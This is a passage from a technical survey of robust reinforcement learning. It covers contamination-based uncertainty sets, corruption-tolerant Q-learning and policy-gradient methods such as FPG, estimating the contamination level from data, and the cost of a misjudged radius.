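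With this contraction, the paper proves that robust Q-learning needs a number of samples of order

SA·t_mix²/((1−γ_H)²η²)

for contamination sets, and the same apart from logarithms for total variation and Wasserstein sets. Here γ_H is the contraction factor and t_mix is the longest mixing time under any policy and any kernel in the set. Learning a policy with an actor-critic method takes on the order of 1/η³ samples. The paper also reports that two other 2025 methods reach 1/η², one by turning the problem into a discounted one and the other by repeatedly sampling the worst-case operator.

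The dependence on η is optimal, but γ_H and t_mix are hard to know in advance. The conditions also exclude many of the tasks that contamination is meant for. They require that the agent can get from any state to any other under every kernel in the set, including the nominal one, so they fail if the simulator never enters a state such as Broken. The three-state task also fails them because its mixing time is infinite.

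Under contamination, the plain span is enough without any of these conditions. For two guesses V and W, the adversary's terms differ by ε(min V − min W) in every state. This constant doesn't affect the span, and the rest of the update carries a factor of 1−ε. Each update therefore multiplies the span of the error by at most 1−ε, whatever the simulator's kernel is. At ε = 0.2, the span falls to a thousandth of its initial size or less after 31 updates.

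### A language model's first guess

All of these sample counts assume that the learner starts from an uninformative table. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* instead gives robust Q-learning a better starting point. BERT, a language model from 2018, takes a maze as text and estimates the optimal robust Q-values. Ordinary training under Wang and Zou's update rule then corrects the estimate. The method assumes that the contamination level ε is known and the nominal kernel is unknown.

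For each maze size, the model learned from 30,000 examples, and preparing the data and training took about 20 hours on average. In mazes of 11 by 11 and 13 by 13 squares, the error then fell faster than when learning started from a table of zeros. In one example, the learner made progress within three episodes, compared with 15 for standard Q-learning.

The advantage is hard to judge because the tasks have very short effective horizons. With γ = 0.7 and training contamination levels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the equivalent discounts γ′ are 0.56, 0.42 and 0.35. At 0.35, a reward ten steps away is discounted to less than 0.003% of its value. Once the learner has an estimate of the kernel, seven passes of ordinary value iteration at that discount reduce the initial error to a thousandth. The language model would have more room to improve learning in a test with a longer horizon.

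The paper also gives a tighter error bound than Wang and Zou's. It uses conformal prediction, which measures the errors on a set of sample mazes and takes a high quantile of them as the bound for a new maze. The new maze and the samples must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee for a whole training run adds up the failure probabilities of all its steps. With 2,000 sample mazes, the smallest failure probability that gives a finite bound at a single step is 1/2,001. The total is about 10% over 200 steps and reaches 100% at 2,001 steps, where the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

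Another theorem bounds the distance between the learned values and the optimal values in the real environment. It requires measuring the discrepancy between the simulated and real environments on sample tasks for which both are available. The maze experiments don't include this comparison.

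## 2019 to 2026: When the training environment is the corrupted one

Suppose a physics engine has a bug, and once in a thousand steps the simulated robot slips through a wall. The real robot will never do this. Here the contamination is in the training environment, so the learner's samples come from

p = (1−ε)p′ + εq

where p′ is the clean kernel in which the agent will act, and q can be anything. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, treat learning from such data as a different notion of robustness from preparing for a shift in deployment.

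### The kernels that could lie behind the samples

Even a learner who knows p and ε exactly can't recover p′, because it doesn't know q. But it can work out which clean kernels are possible. Since εq(x) is never negative, p(x) is at least (1−ε)p′(x), so

p′(x) ≤ p(x)/(1−ε) for every state x

Conversely, if this inequality holds, then q(x) = [p(x) − (1−ε)p′(x)]/ε has no negative entries and sums to 1, so p′ could be the clean kernel.

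This reversed set puts an upper limit on each probability, whereas the original contamination set puts a lower limit. The lowest average of V in the reversed set comes from giving the worst state as much probability as its limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This is the same as discarding the best outcomes under p, up to a total probability of ε, and averaging the rest. In finance, this average over the worst 1 − ε of outcomes is known as conditional value at risk.

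Of the two actions from the comparison with total variation, A always leads to a state worth 10, and B leads with equal probability to a state worth 20 or 0. At ε = 0.1, A keeps its value of 10 because all its outcomes are the same. For B, the state worth 0 can have a probability of at most 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556, which leaves 0.444 for the state worth 20 and gives a worst-case average of 8.89. Under the original set, both actions were worth 9. The planner now prefers A. An ordinary planner with a shorter horizon would have no reason to, because A and B have the same average when B's two outcomes are equally likely.

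In the three-state task with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, always going left is worth 4.14. That is much closer to the ordinary value of 4.26 than to the value of 3.09 under contamination in deployment, because the transitions back to Start are certain, so corruption can't have changed them. Always going right is worth 0, because right leads to Good only a tenth of the time and corruption could account for all of those transitions.

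### No state that training never reaches

If p(x) = 0, the upper limit on p′(x) is also 0, so the adversary can never send the agent to a state that the simulator doesn't reach from the same state and action. Under the original set, the adversary could send the agent to Broken from anywhere.

*ORVIT* (2025) describes an "information deficit" in ordinary robust learning: deployment may lead to states that the agent never visited in training. The reversed model rules this out, given enough samples, but only by assuming that the simulator contains every hazard. The smallest ε that covers a given change shows how the strengths of the two models are swapped:

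| Training kernel p | Deployment kernel p′ | ε if deployment is contaminated | ε if training is contaminated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 1 |

The reversed set therefore protects against relying on the charging station that exists only in the simulator, where the robot finds it with probability 0.01. An ε of 0.01 is enough to remove the station and lower the worst-case average to 0. The reversed set also fits Wang and Zou's experiments that trained on a noisy task and tested on a clean one, although their algorithm uses the original set.

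Learning is harder, however, because the worst-case average isn't linear in p, so estimates from single transitions are again too optimistic. For B they average to 10 instead of 8.89. An equivalent formula offers a way out:

worst-case E[V] = max over c of [ c − E_p[max(c − V, 0)]/(1−ε) ]

For B the best cutoff c is 20, which gives 20 − 10/0.9 = 8.89. For any fixed c, the expression is an ordinary average, so one transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. A learner could adjust a cutoff for each state and action as it learns, much as Mandal and colleagues do for chi-square sets, but without the square root that complicates their method.

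### Who can change the record

The reversed set describes contamination by a fixed kernel, but an adversary who tampers with the training record can watch the learner and choose when to interfere. How well the learner can do depends on what this adversary can see and is allowed to change.

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, let the adversary choose the rewards and transitions in C of the training episodes. Their examples of corruption include click fraud in online advertising and patients who don't follow their prescriptions. The learner doesn't know C, and all the corrupted episodes may come at the start. Early corruption especially harms learners that try whichever action still has the highest potential, because a few bad results can make them neglect the best action. Choosing at random among all actions not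 yet ruled out is more cautious but explores too slowly. If a goal requires the right choice between two actions on each of 20 steps, a random learner reaches it about once in a million episodes.

Lykouris and colleagues combine the two strategies. They run several learners side by side, some fast but easily misled, others slower and more tolerant of corruption, and let the tolerant ones correct the fast ones. With T steps in total, their regret bound is

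(C+1) · [ √(SAT) + SA(C+S) ]

times a power of the episode length, leaving out logarithms. As *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* points out, this says nothing once C reaches about √T. After a hundred million steps, that is ten thousand episodes. If a fixed share of episodes is corrupt, C grows in proportion to T and always passes this limit eventually.

The adversary in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* may corrupt a fixed share ε of episodes. It sees the agent's action and the true outcome before deciding whether to replace the reward and the next state. The paper compares it to a malicious chatbot user, who controls everything the chatbot experiences in that conversation. The adversary in Lykouris and colleagues' model has less information because it must commit at the start of each episode, so the learner can still surprise it by randomising.

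Ye and colleagues' adversary sees the state and action and then changes the probabilities of the next state. It can't change the reward, which the learner knows, and it can't make the agent reach a state that has zero probability under the clean kernel. Its budget C limits the sum of the largest relative changes over all episodes. Raising the probability of a fault from 0.01 to 0.02 uses 1 unit, while changing (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) uses 0.2. A given change in probability therefore uses more of the budget when the event is rare.

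| Source | What the adversary sees first | What it may change | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lykouris and colleagues | earlier episodes | rewards and transitions | C episodes |
| *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* | the action and its true outcome | reward and next state | a share ε of episodes |
| Ye and colleagues | the state and action | probabilities of possible next states | total relative change C |

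Ye and colleagues' learner fits a transition model by maximum likelihood and gives less weight to samples from unfamiliar situations, where there are few other observations to offset a false one. Its regret over T episodes is of order √T + C, ignoring factors for the episode length and the complexity of the model class. Because C is added to √T rather than multiplied by it, the bound remains useful when corruption grows in proportion to T. If C = 0.01T and the reward per episode is at most 1, the average regret per episode approaches a constant of order 0.01. Ye and colleagues also prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to C.

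An ε defined per episode isn't comparable with the ε of the contamination set, which is defined per transition. If an adversary corrupts each transition independently with probability 1%, about 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one corrupted transition.

### An error that more data can't remove

With ε = 0.1, the clean value of action B can be as low as 8.89, or as high as 11.11 if the corruption consisted entirely of bad outcomes. Unlimited samples from p don't narrow this range. A learner choosing between B and a certain 10 may therefore lose up to 1.11 whichever it picks.

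*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* uses this kind of ambiguity to prove a lower bound for every algorithm. The proof uses two environments with the same starting state. In both, a "known" action leads from that state with probability 1/2 to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. An "uncertain" action reaches the rewarding state with probability (1−ε)/2 in the first environment and (1+ε)/2 in the second, so the known action is better in the first and the uncertain action is better in the second.

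A single random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, can decide the outcome of the uncertain action in both environments. In each, the agent reaches the rewarding state if the number is below that environment's probability of reaching it. The outcomes differ only if the number falls between (1−ε)/2 and (1+ε)/2, which has probability ε. An adversary in the first environment can replace exactly these outcomes, making the record look as if it came from the second.

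The number of outcomes to replace varies by chance, but it stays within the adversary's budget about half the time. The learner then has no better option than to guess. Whatever the algorithm, in at least one environment it chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/4, and the mistake costs

ε/(2(1−γ))

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.5, in a task where either action is worth about 50. (With payments starting one step after the choice, the exact cost is γ times this expression.)

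### Filtering the policy gradient

The same paper also studies how close an algorithm can get to this limit, starting from an existing method called the natural policy gradient. In each round of this method, the learner runs a batch of episodes, fits a weighted sum of features to the rewards that followed each action, and makes actions with high fitted values more likely. Corruption can affect the policy only through this fit.

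If the false rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, a small share of them can't move the fit far. The ordinary method, unmodified, then finds a policy whose loss is at most of order √ε. If false rewards can have any size, a single enormous one can ruin the fit. The paper's Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) therefore replaces ordinary least squares with a filter called SEVER. SEVER fits the data and computes how strongly each point pulls on the fit. It then finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, removes the points that pull unusually hard in that direction, and fits again. It stops when the remaining variation is small enough to be ordinary noise.

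Neither method requires knowing ε. The filter needs a threshold based on how noisy clean data are, rather than the share of data to remove. But both guarantees assume the learner can start its runs from a distribution that covers the situations a good policy encounters. When the learner has to find those situations by exploring, the paper's guarantee weakens to order ε^(1/7), and choosing the method's settings requires knowing ε.

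For FPG, the guaranteed loss is of order

ε^(1/4)/(1−γ)²

apart from factors for the number of actions and the features. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is about 32, although no policy can be worth more than 10. At this γ, ε has to be below 0.0001 before the expression falls under 10. The paper leaves open how much of the gap between its upper and lower bounds is avoidable.

The experimental results look much better than the bound. In six simulated control tasks, an adversary corrupts 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a factor between 1 and 64, chosen to do the most damage to each learner. TRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, fails completely on all six. FPG, which adds the filter to TRPO, performs about as well as TRPO does without an attack. In one demonstration with a factor of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO ran backwards, while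 one trained with FPG ran forwards.

This attack is easier to filter than the one in the theorem. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, the filter caught more of the false data as the factor grew, and plain TRPO performed well with factors up to 4. A smarter adversary would keep its changes just small enough to pass the filter. The attack also changes only rewards, so the experiments don't test corrupted transitions, which the theorem allows.

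### Q-learning with trimmed rewards

Restricting corruption to rewards also makes Q-learning easier to protect. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, first show that ordinary Q-learning can fail badly. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another always earns −1, but an adversary replaces 1% of the first action's rewards with −300 and 1% of the second's with 300. The average observed rewards become −2.01 and 2.01, so the learner prefers the wrong action. The adversary can make the error arbitrarily large by using larger false rewards.

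Their algorithm estimates the mean reward for each state and action from all past rewards. It splits this record in half and uses the first half to find a low and a high cutoff, with a share of about 8ε of the rewards beyond each. In the second half, it moves every reward outside the cutoffs to the nearer cutoff, then takes the average. The guarantee requires ε to be below 1/16, the point at which the two cutoffs would meet in the middle. The algorithm also caps the estimate itself, because the trimmed average is reliable only with high probability and one extreme estimate could spread through the table.

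The learner has a simulator that returns a sample for every state and action at each iteration. After T iterations, the error in the Q-values is at most of order

1/((1−γ)^(5/2)·√T) + √ε/(1−γ)

for rewards between −1 and 1, leaving out logarithms. The first term is the usual sampling error, and the second doesn't shrink with more data. (The abstract gives the second term as order ε, but the theorem has √ε.) The result also requires that at most a share ε of the rewards is false at every point in the run, so the adversary can't save up its budget for a concentrated attack at the start, as it can in Lykouris and colleagues' model.

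Maity and Mitra conjecture that the √ε term is unavoidable. If the range of the clean rewards is known, say −1 to 1, a much simpler method does better. It clips every observed reward to that range and runs ordinary Q-learning, without needing to know ε. Clipping doesn't change clean rewards, and if each reward is false with probability ε, it limits the error in the average reward to 2ε. The Q-values then converge to within 2ε/(1−γ) of the correct ones.

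An error of order √ε is unavoidable when clean rewards have no fixed range. Suppose ε = 0.01 and an action earns 10 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, so its mean reward is 0.1. The learner can't tell this action from one that never earns anything but has false rewards of 10 in 1% of its record. The two means differ by 0.1, which is √ε, even though the variance of the clean rewards is less than 1. Maity and Mitra mention that clipping isn't reliable for such rewards, and their algorithm extends to them.

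*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extends the method to a learner that follows a single sequence of transitions, as Wang and Zou's does. Each reward is now false with probability ε, and clean rewards need only a finite variance. To limit the dependence between successive observations, the learner uses only one observation from each block of steps, and the sampling error grows with the square root of the block length. The learner doesn't need to know the range of the rewards, because it uses a limit that grows over time and eventually exceeds the correct one.

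They also prove that an error of order √ε/(1−γ) is unavoidable, even for a learner that sees a reward for every state and action at every step. Their upper bound on the corruption error is larger by a factor of 1/μ_min, where μ_min is again the share of steps spent on the least visited state-action pair. They attribute this factor to the difficulty of learning about a rarely visited pair when its data are poisoned, but it probably comes from the proof. In their model, the share of false rewards is on average the same for every pair, and the lemma behind the theorem bounds the error in each estimated reward by order √ε without this factor. Errors of that size change the optimal Q-values by at most order √ε/(1−γ).

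Both versions need ε as an input to set the cutoffs. In the 2026 paper, an upper bound on ε also works, and the guarantee then holds with that bound in place of ε. Supplying 0.04 when the true share is 0.01 doubles the guaranteed error. If clean rewards contain no noise, more than half the observations for each pair are exactly right in the long run, so their median recovers the reward without error.

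This method does not yet handle corrupted transitions, which can do more damage than bounded false rewards. A false reward changes the estimate by the difference between two rewards, but a false next state changes it by the difference between two values, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ).

### Corruption in training and in deployment

A robot may train in a simulator with glitches and then enter a building with hazards that the simulator lacked. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, lists worst-case objectives for the learner and down-weighting corrupted samples as separate approaches to robustness. The two contamination models are easy to combine at the level of a single transition.

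Let ε₁ be the level in training and ε₂ the level in deployment. The adversary first chooses the clean kernel that could lie behind the samples, then mixes in an arbitrary distribution. The worst-case average is

(1−ε₂) × (average of V over its worst 1−ε₁ share under p) + ε₂·min V

With both levels at 0.1 and no state worth less than 0, action A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and action B is worth 0.9 × 8.89 = 8. These are the values under a total variation set of level 0.1.

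The total variation set of level ε contains exactly the deployment kernels that are possible when training and deployment are both contaminated at level ε. If p and p′ each give weight 1−ε to the same clean distribution and weight ε to an arbitrary one, their total variation distance is at most ε. Conversely, two distributions within that distance share at least 1−ε of their probability, and the shared part can serve as the clean distribution.

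Contamination in deployment still only shortens the planning horizon. A planner that guards against total variation shifts of up to ε in the transition probabilities therefore chooses the same policies as one that uses the discount γ(1−ε) and ignores the best ε share of each action's outcomes.

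## 2010 to 2026: Estimating the contamination level from data

Simulator samples can't help an engineer choose ε, as the example of the two factories showed. Given the states and actions that the agent visits, the probability of a simulator record is the product of the nominal probabilities p(s′|s,a) of its transitions, which doesn't depend on ε. Anything an algorithm computes from the record therefore has the same distribution whether ε is 0 or 0.5. Even a billion transitions won't change a Bayesian's belief about ε if the prior on ε is independent of p.

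Reporting a range instead of a single number doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an algorithm turns the record into an interval that must contain the correct ε with probability at least 95%, whatever ε is. Since the distribution of the interval doesn't depend on ε, the interval must contain each number between 0 and 1 with probability at least 95%, so its average length is at least 0.95. An engineer could do as well without a simulator by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 95%, and an empty interval otherwise.

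### The largest share of the simulator in the world

Now suppose that the robot has made some trips in deployment, so that the engineer has samples from both p and p′. The smallest sufficient ε, which is 1 minus the lowest ratio p′(x)/p(x), is then something she can estimate. Statisticians call this mixture proportion estimation. In its general form, a distribution F is a mixture

F = (1−κ)G + κH

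and the task is to estimate κ from samples of F and H, with no information about G. For the robot, F is the deployment kernel p′, H is the nominal kernel p, G is the adversary's q, and κ is 1−ε.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, took up this problem in order to detect novelties when only the normal class has labelled examples. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) credits them with the first treatment that doesn't assume a particular family of distributions.

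The difficulty is that G may itself contain some of H. Suppose a fault interrupts one in ten of the robot's moves, and half of the interrupted moves end exactly as the simulator would have predicted. Then

p′ = 0.9p + 0.1 × (0.5p + 0.5J) = 0.95p + 0.05J

where J is the distribution of the moves that really go wrong. The fault rate is 0.1, but the deployment data look exactly as they would with a fault rate of 0.05 and faults that always follow J. No number of transitions can separate the two.

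The data do determine the largest possible κ. As *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) recounts, Blanchard and colleagues proved that it equals the lowest value of F(S)/H(S) over all events S with H(S) > 0. In a table of states, this is the lowest ratio p′(x)/p(x), as in the formula for the smallest sufficient ε. The largest κ is the correct one if G contains no share of H, a condition known as irreducibility. For the robot, irreducibility means that at least one next state the simulator can reach has probability zero under q.

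*Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) describes the same situation in terms of the likelihood, which is flat over a range of mixing proportions and falls above the largest of them. For the robot, every ε from the smallest value that can account for the data up to 1 fits equally well, and smaller values fit worse.

A planner needs only the smallest sufficient ε, so she does not have to know the fault rate. In the example, a contamination set of level 0.05 already contains p′, so the guarantee holds even though the fault rate is 0.1.

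### How fast the estimate improves

According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Blanchard and colleagues also found an estimator of the largest κ that converges to the correct value for every pair of distributions, but no single rate of convergence can hold for all pairs. For any number n of deployment transitions, a simulator could reach some state with probability 1/(100n). The smallest sufficient ε is 1 if that state doesn't exist in the world, and 0 if the world matches the simulator exactly. In both cases, n transitions will miss the state with probability of about 99% or more.

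With a fixed table the speed is easy to calculate. Take a next state that the simulator reaches with probability 0.01 from some state-action pair, and suppose that enough simulator runs have fixed this number precisely. After n deployment transitions from the same pair, the observed frequency divided by 0.01 estimates p′/p. If p′ is also about 0.01, the standard error of this ratio is

√(0.01 × 0.99/n) / 0.01 ≈ 9.95/√n

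For a standard error of 0.05, n has to be about 40,000. The number depends mostly on how rare the state is:

| Nominal probability of the next state | Deployment transitions for a standard error of 0.05 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 3,600 |
| 0.01 | 39,600 |
| 0.001 | 399,600 |

All of these transitions must start from the same state-action pair. If the robot visits that pair once in a thousand steps, 40,000 visits take 40 million steps, or about 46 days at ten steps per second. By then the engineer would have so much data from the real environment that they might not need the simulator.

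The lowest of many noisy ratios also tends to be too low. Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely next states, the world matches the simulator exactly, and the engineer records 10,000 transitions. Each ratio then has a standard error of about 0.1, and the lowest of the hundred is typically around 0.75, so she estimates the smallest sufficient ε as about 0.25 when the correct value is 0. The error is larger with rarer states, since a single state that she never observes raises the estimate to 1.

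Showing that ε is too small is much easier than showing that it is large enough. If a next state has nominal probability 0.5 and occurs 300 times in 1,000 deployment transitions, ε has to be around 0.4, so that one count rules out a level of 0.1. To confirm that 0.1 is enough, the engineer has to check every next state of every state-action pair. If a next state has nominal probability 0.01, the lower 95% limit on the ratio of its true probability to its nominal one typically reaches 0.9 only after about 27,000 transitions, even when the world matches the simulator exactly.

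There is a cheaper check for an engineer who has already chosen a policy. Let V be the policy's robust value at level ε. The promise V is safe if, for the policy's action in each state, the average of V over the real next states is at least

(1−ε)·E_p[V] + ε·min V

because one step in the real environment then never earns less than V assumes. This requires an average of V instead of a separate ratio for each next state. For an action like B, which leads with equal probability to a state worth 20 or 0, 400 transitions are enough to determine the required ε to within a standard error of 0.05. For the charging station that the robot finds with probability 0.01, the number is again about 40,000, since the whole value depends on the rare event. (The engineer has to fix the policy and V before she looks at the deployment data, and a different policy needs a new check.)

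### An adversary who waits

Even a perfect estimate of p′ describes only the period in which the engineer collected the data. If a robot makes 1,000 moves without a fault, a fault rate above 0.3% is implausible, provided that faults occur independently and at a constant rate. But an attacker can vary his rate. If he plans to stay inactive for the first million moves and then take over every move, the first million transitions come from p, and their record has the same distribution as if he didn't exist. As with simulator data, the probability of the record doesn't depend on the attacker's later budget.

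This can happen without malice. Trials in July contain no information about ice on the loading ramp in January. Lim and colleagues' tests, which continue during operation, can detect such a change, but only after the losses have begun.

A limit on what an adversary can do has to come from outside the recorded data, such as from a motor's maximum force or a radio jammer's battery life. These limits are rarely easy to convert into a contamination level for each transition.

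### Estimating without knowing ε

In statistics the question of an unknown ε has a longer history, mostly for contaminated samples. A point estimate often doesn't need ε. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give the median as the leading example. For normal data with variance 1, it lies within

2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε)

of the correct mean with probability at least 95%, when n is large and ε small. Calculating a median doesn't require ε, and yet its error is of the best possible order for every ε in this range.

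Many other estimators have a setting that depends on ε, and statisticians can choose it with Lepski's method. They run the estimator at several candidate levels, such as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and draw an interval around each result, as wide as the error bound for that level. With high probability, the intervals for the correct level and all higher levels contain the correct value, so they all overlap. They then pick the lowest candidate whose interval overlaps those of all higher candidates. This candidate is no higher than the correct level, and its interval overlaps the correct level's, so its estimate is at most a small multiple of the usual error from the correct value.

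Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, report that this method lets them estimate the mean knowing only that ε is below about 0.28. The error in d dimensions is of order √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε), close to the best possible. Minsker and Ndaoud (2020), in *Robust and efficient mean estimation*, split the data into blocks and give less weight to the means of blocks with a large spread. Their basic version needs an upper bound on ε, but they also describe one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues use their ε-free test to run a tournament between candidate distributions and choose the one that loses the fewest comparisons.

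Estimators can't always adapt to an unknown ε. Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, estimate the height of a probability density at one point. When the contamination is arbitrary and only ε or only the density's smoothness is unknown, the error grows by just a logarithmic factor. They prove that no estimator can adapt to both at once.

### Why an interval costs more

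Lepski's method gives a good estimate but doesn't show how accurate it is. The contamination level it selects can be far below the correct one, so a confidence interval based on that level may be much too short. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) makes the same point about regression, where turning an error bound into an interval requires a value of ε, which is usually unavailable.

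In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, determined how large this cost is for the mean of a normal distribution in d dimensions. If ε is known, the smallest possible diameter of a confidence set is of order

√(d/n) + ε

If the statistician knows only that ε is at most 0.05, it is of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

For d = 1, this is Luo and Gao's earlier result. Halving the first term requires four times as many observations when ε is known, but when ε is unknown it requires raising n/d to its fourth power, for example from 10,000 to 10¹⁶.

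An interval that allows for contamination still has to be longer when the data are clean, because the statistician doesn't know that they are. Suppose a million observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The usual 95% interval is about 0.004 long. But a mixture of 95% from a normal distribution with mean 0.01 and variance 1 and 5% from a suitable contaminating distribution has almost the same density up to about 5.1 standard deviations above zero. A million clean observations usually include none beyond that point. The same is true of a mean of −0.01, with the signs reversed. An interval that allows for 5% contamination therefore has to contain both values, which makes it at least 0.02 long.

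These formulas leave out constants that matter here. For a million clean observations, Luo and Gao's interval is about 0.9 long. A simpler method is to assume the maximum ε of 0.05 throughout. That much contamination can move the median by at most about 0.066, so the median plus or minus 0.07 is a valid interval only 0.14 long. Luo and Gao dismiss this kind of interval because it doesn't shrink as the data grow or the contamination falls. Their objection is correct in the limit, but no realistic sample is large enough to make their interval shorter.

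Computation is another obstacle when ε is unknown. With a known ε, fast algorithms build confidence sets whose diameter is of the best possible order, even in many dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that to reach a diameter of order 1/√m in d dimensions without knowing ε, a broad class of algorithms needs either exponentially many queries to the data or a number of samples of order d raised to a multiple of m.

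An unknown ε makes confidence intervals longer even when the adversary is restricted. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) let the adversary shift the means of a share ε of the observations, but all observations have the same normal measurement noise. If the noise variance is also unknown, no valid interval can be shorter than order n^(−1/8), where n is the number of observations, so halving this limit takes 256 times as many observations.

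### Two explanations for the same failures

Transitions in a tabular model are closer to coin tosses than to normally distributed measurements, and for coin tosses the result can be even worse. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, consider a record with 10% ones and 90% zeros. The probability of a one could be 0.1 with clean data, or 0 with a tenth of the data false. A valid confidence interval has to include both values, so it is at least 0.1 long however many observations there are.

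If a robot slips on 10% of its moves in a corrupted simulator, the real robot may slip just as often or never, and longer simulations won't show which. A record with no slips is the exception, because false data can't completely hide a substantial slip rate when ε is below 1/2. After 10,000 moves without a slip, Cho and colleagues' interval for the slip probability runs only from 0 to about 0.0015.

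Choosing an uncertainty set is more like interval estimation than point estimation. The planner's guarantee depends on whether the set contains p′, and a good estimate of p′ whose error is unknown can't support that guarantee. An estimate of ε that is right on average can't support it either, because it will be too low about half the time.

However, these theorems don't carry over directly, because they concern estimating a clean parameter from contaminated samples, while a planner with samples from deployment wants to estimate the contaminated kernel itself. She faces two difficulties: a rare event requires 40,000 transitions where a common one requires 400, and an adversary may wait before acting.

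### The cost of a wrong level

How much does it matter if ε is wrong? Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the planner assumes ε, and the correct level is ε*, which is higher. Let V be a policy's robust value at level ε. Applying one robust update with level ε* instead lowers V in each state by

γ(ε*−ε) × (E_p[V] − min V)

The bracket is at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of V. Since robust values are ordinary values at the discount γ(1−ε) plus a constant, this difference is at most 1/(1−γ(1−ε)). Each further update can lower the values by at most γ times as much as the one before, so the sum of all the changes is at most

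γ(ε*−ε) / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−ε)))

This is the most by which the planner can overstate the robust value. The table gives it for an assumed level of 0.05 and a correct level of 0.10:

| γ | Largest possible value | Limit on the overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 83 |

The limit for γ = 0.99 is pessimistic because it assumes that the worst state is as far as possible below the average at every step, even just after the adversary has sent the agent there. But large errors do occur. Suppose a machine takes twelve steps to set up and then earns 1 per step, and the worst possible outcome is having to restart the set-up. At γ = 0.99, its robust value at the start is 47.9 for ε = 0.05 and 25.0 for ε = 0.10. If the true level is 0.10, an engineer who assumes 0.05 promises almost twice the value she can guarantee, even though the machine has only one policy and she can't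 have chosen the wrong one.

A gap of 0.05 is also only one standard error of the estimate from 40,000 transitions. To lower the limit to 5 at γ = 0.99, she would need to know ε to within about 0.003. For a next state with nominal probability 0.01, it takes about 11 million transitions from the one state-action pair to get a standard error that small.

Setting ε too high keeps the guarantee valid but can reduce the reward the agent collects, as in the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 1.5 after three steps.

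### Tuning the radius on returns

The most direct approach in practice is to train policies with several radii and keep whichever does best in tests. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries five radii from 1 to 50 on a simulated hopping robot, at three levels of test noise. These radii measure a different kind of set, so they aren't shares of probability. At the lowest noise level, a small radius is enough. At the highest, a radius of 1 does poorly, and a radius of 20 or 50 restores performance.

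*Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) finds a similar pattern for a controller that learns from recorded data. Raising the radius up to a tuned value lowers the long-run cost across different training sets. With some of these sets, the tuned controller matches one with full information, although its results vary much more across tests.

Both results suggest that the radius matters and that a sweep can find a good one. But a sweep needs test conditions that resemble deployment, and an engineer who knows the noise level in deployment already has much of the information that ε is supposed to supply. The best radius's test score also tends to overstate its true performance, an effect Ou and Bi mention as the optimizer's curse. If five radii are equally good and each gets 25 test episodes, the highest average return can be expected to exceed the true mean by about 0.23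 standard deviations of a single episode's return.

More episodes reduce this error, but the result is still an average rather than a worst case. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 episodes will probably not appear in a few hundred tests, so the sweep tends to select a radius that doesn't account for it.

Another option is to use several radii together. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides its uncertainty set into levels whose radii increase up to a maximum. This may make the policy less sensitive to any one radius, but someone still has to set the maximum.

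### Sets built from counts

An engineer with deployment data can also build the set from confidence intervals instead of using ε. Grand-Clément suggests basing each transition's radius on the number of times the transition appears in the data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard version, which has a separate interval for each state, action and next state. If a state-action pair has no data, its intervals run from 0 to 1. To be 95% sure that all the intervals are correct at once, the learner divides the permitted 5% probability of error among them.

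Dividing a 5% failure probability among all the intervals widens them less than one might expect. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 40,000 transition probabilities, so each interval may fail with a probability of only about one in 800,000. Under a normal approximation, this makes the intervals about 2.5 times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals, and six times as much data would offset the increase.

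Intervals also work better than a contamination set for rare events. Suppose a next state of nominal probability 0.01 occurs 10 times in 1,000 deployment transitions. An ordinary 95% interval for its probability is about 0.005 to 0.018. To cover the lower end, a contamination set around p would need an ε of about 0.52, which would let the adversary redirect more than half of all transitions. The interval set allows only small changes in the probability of each next state.

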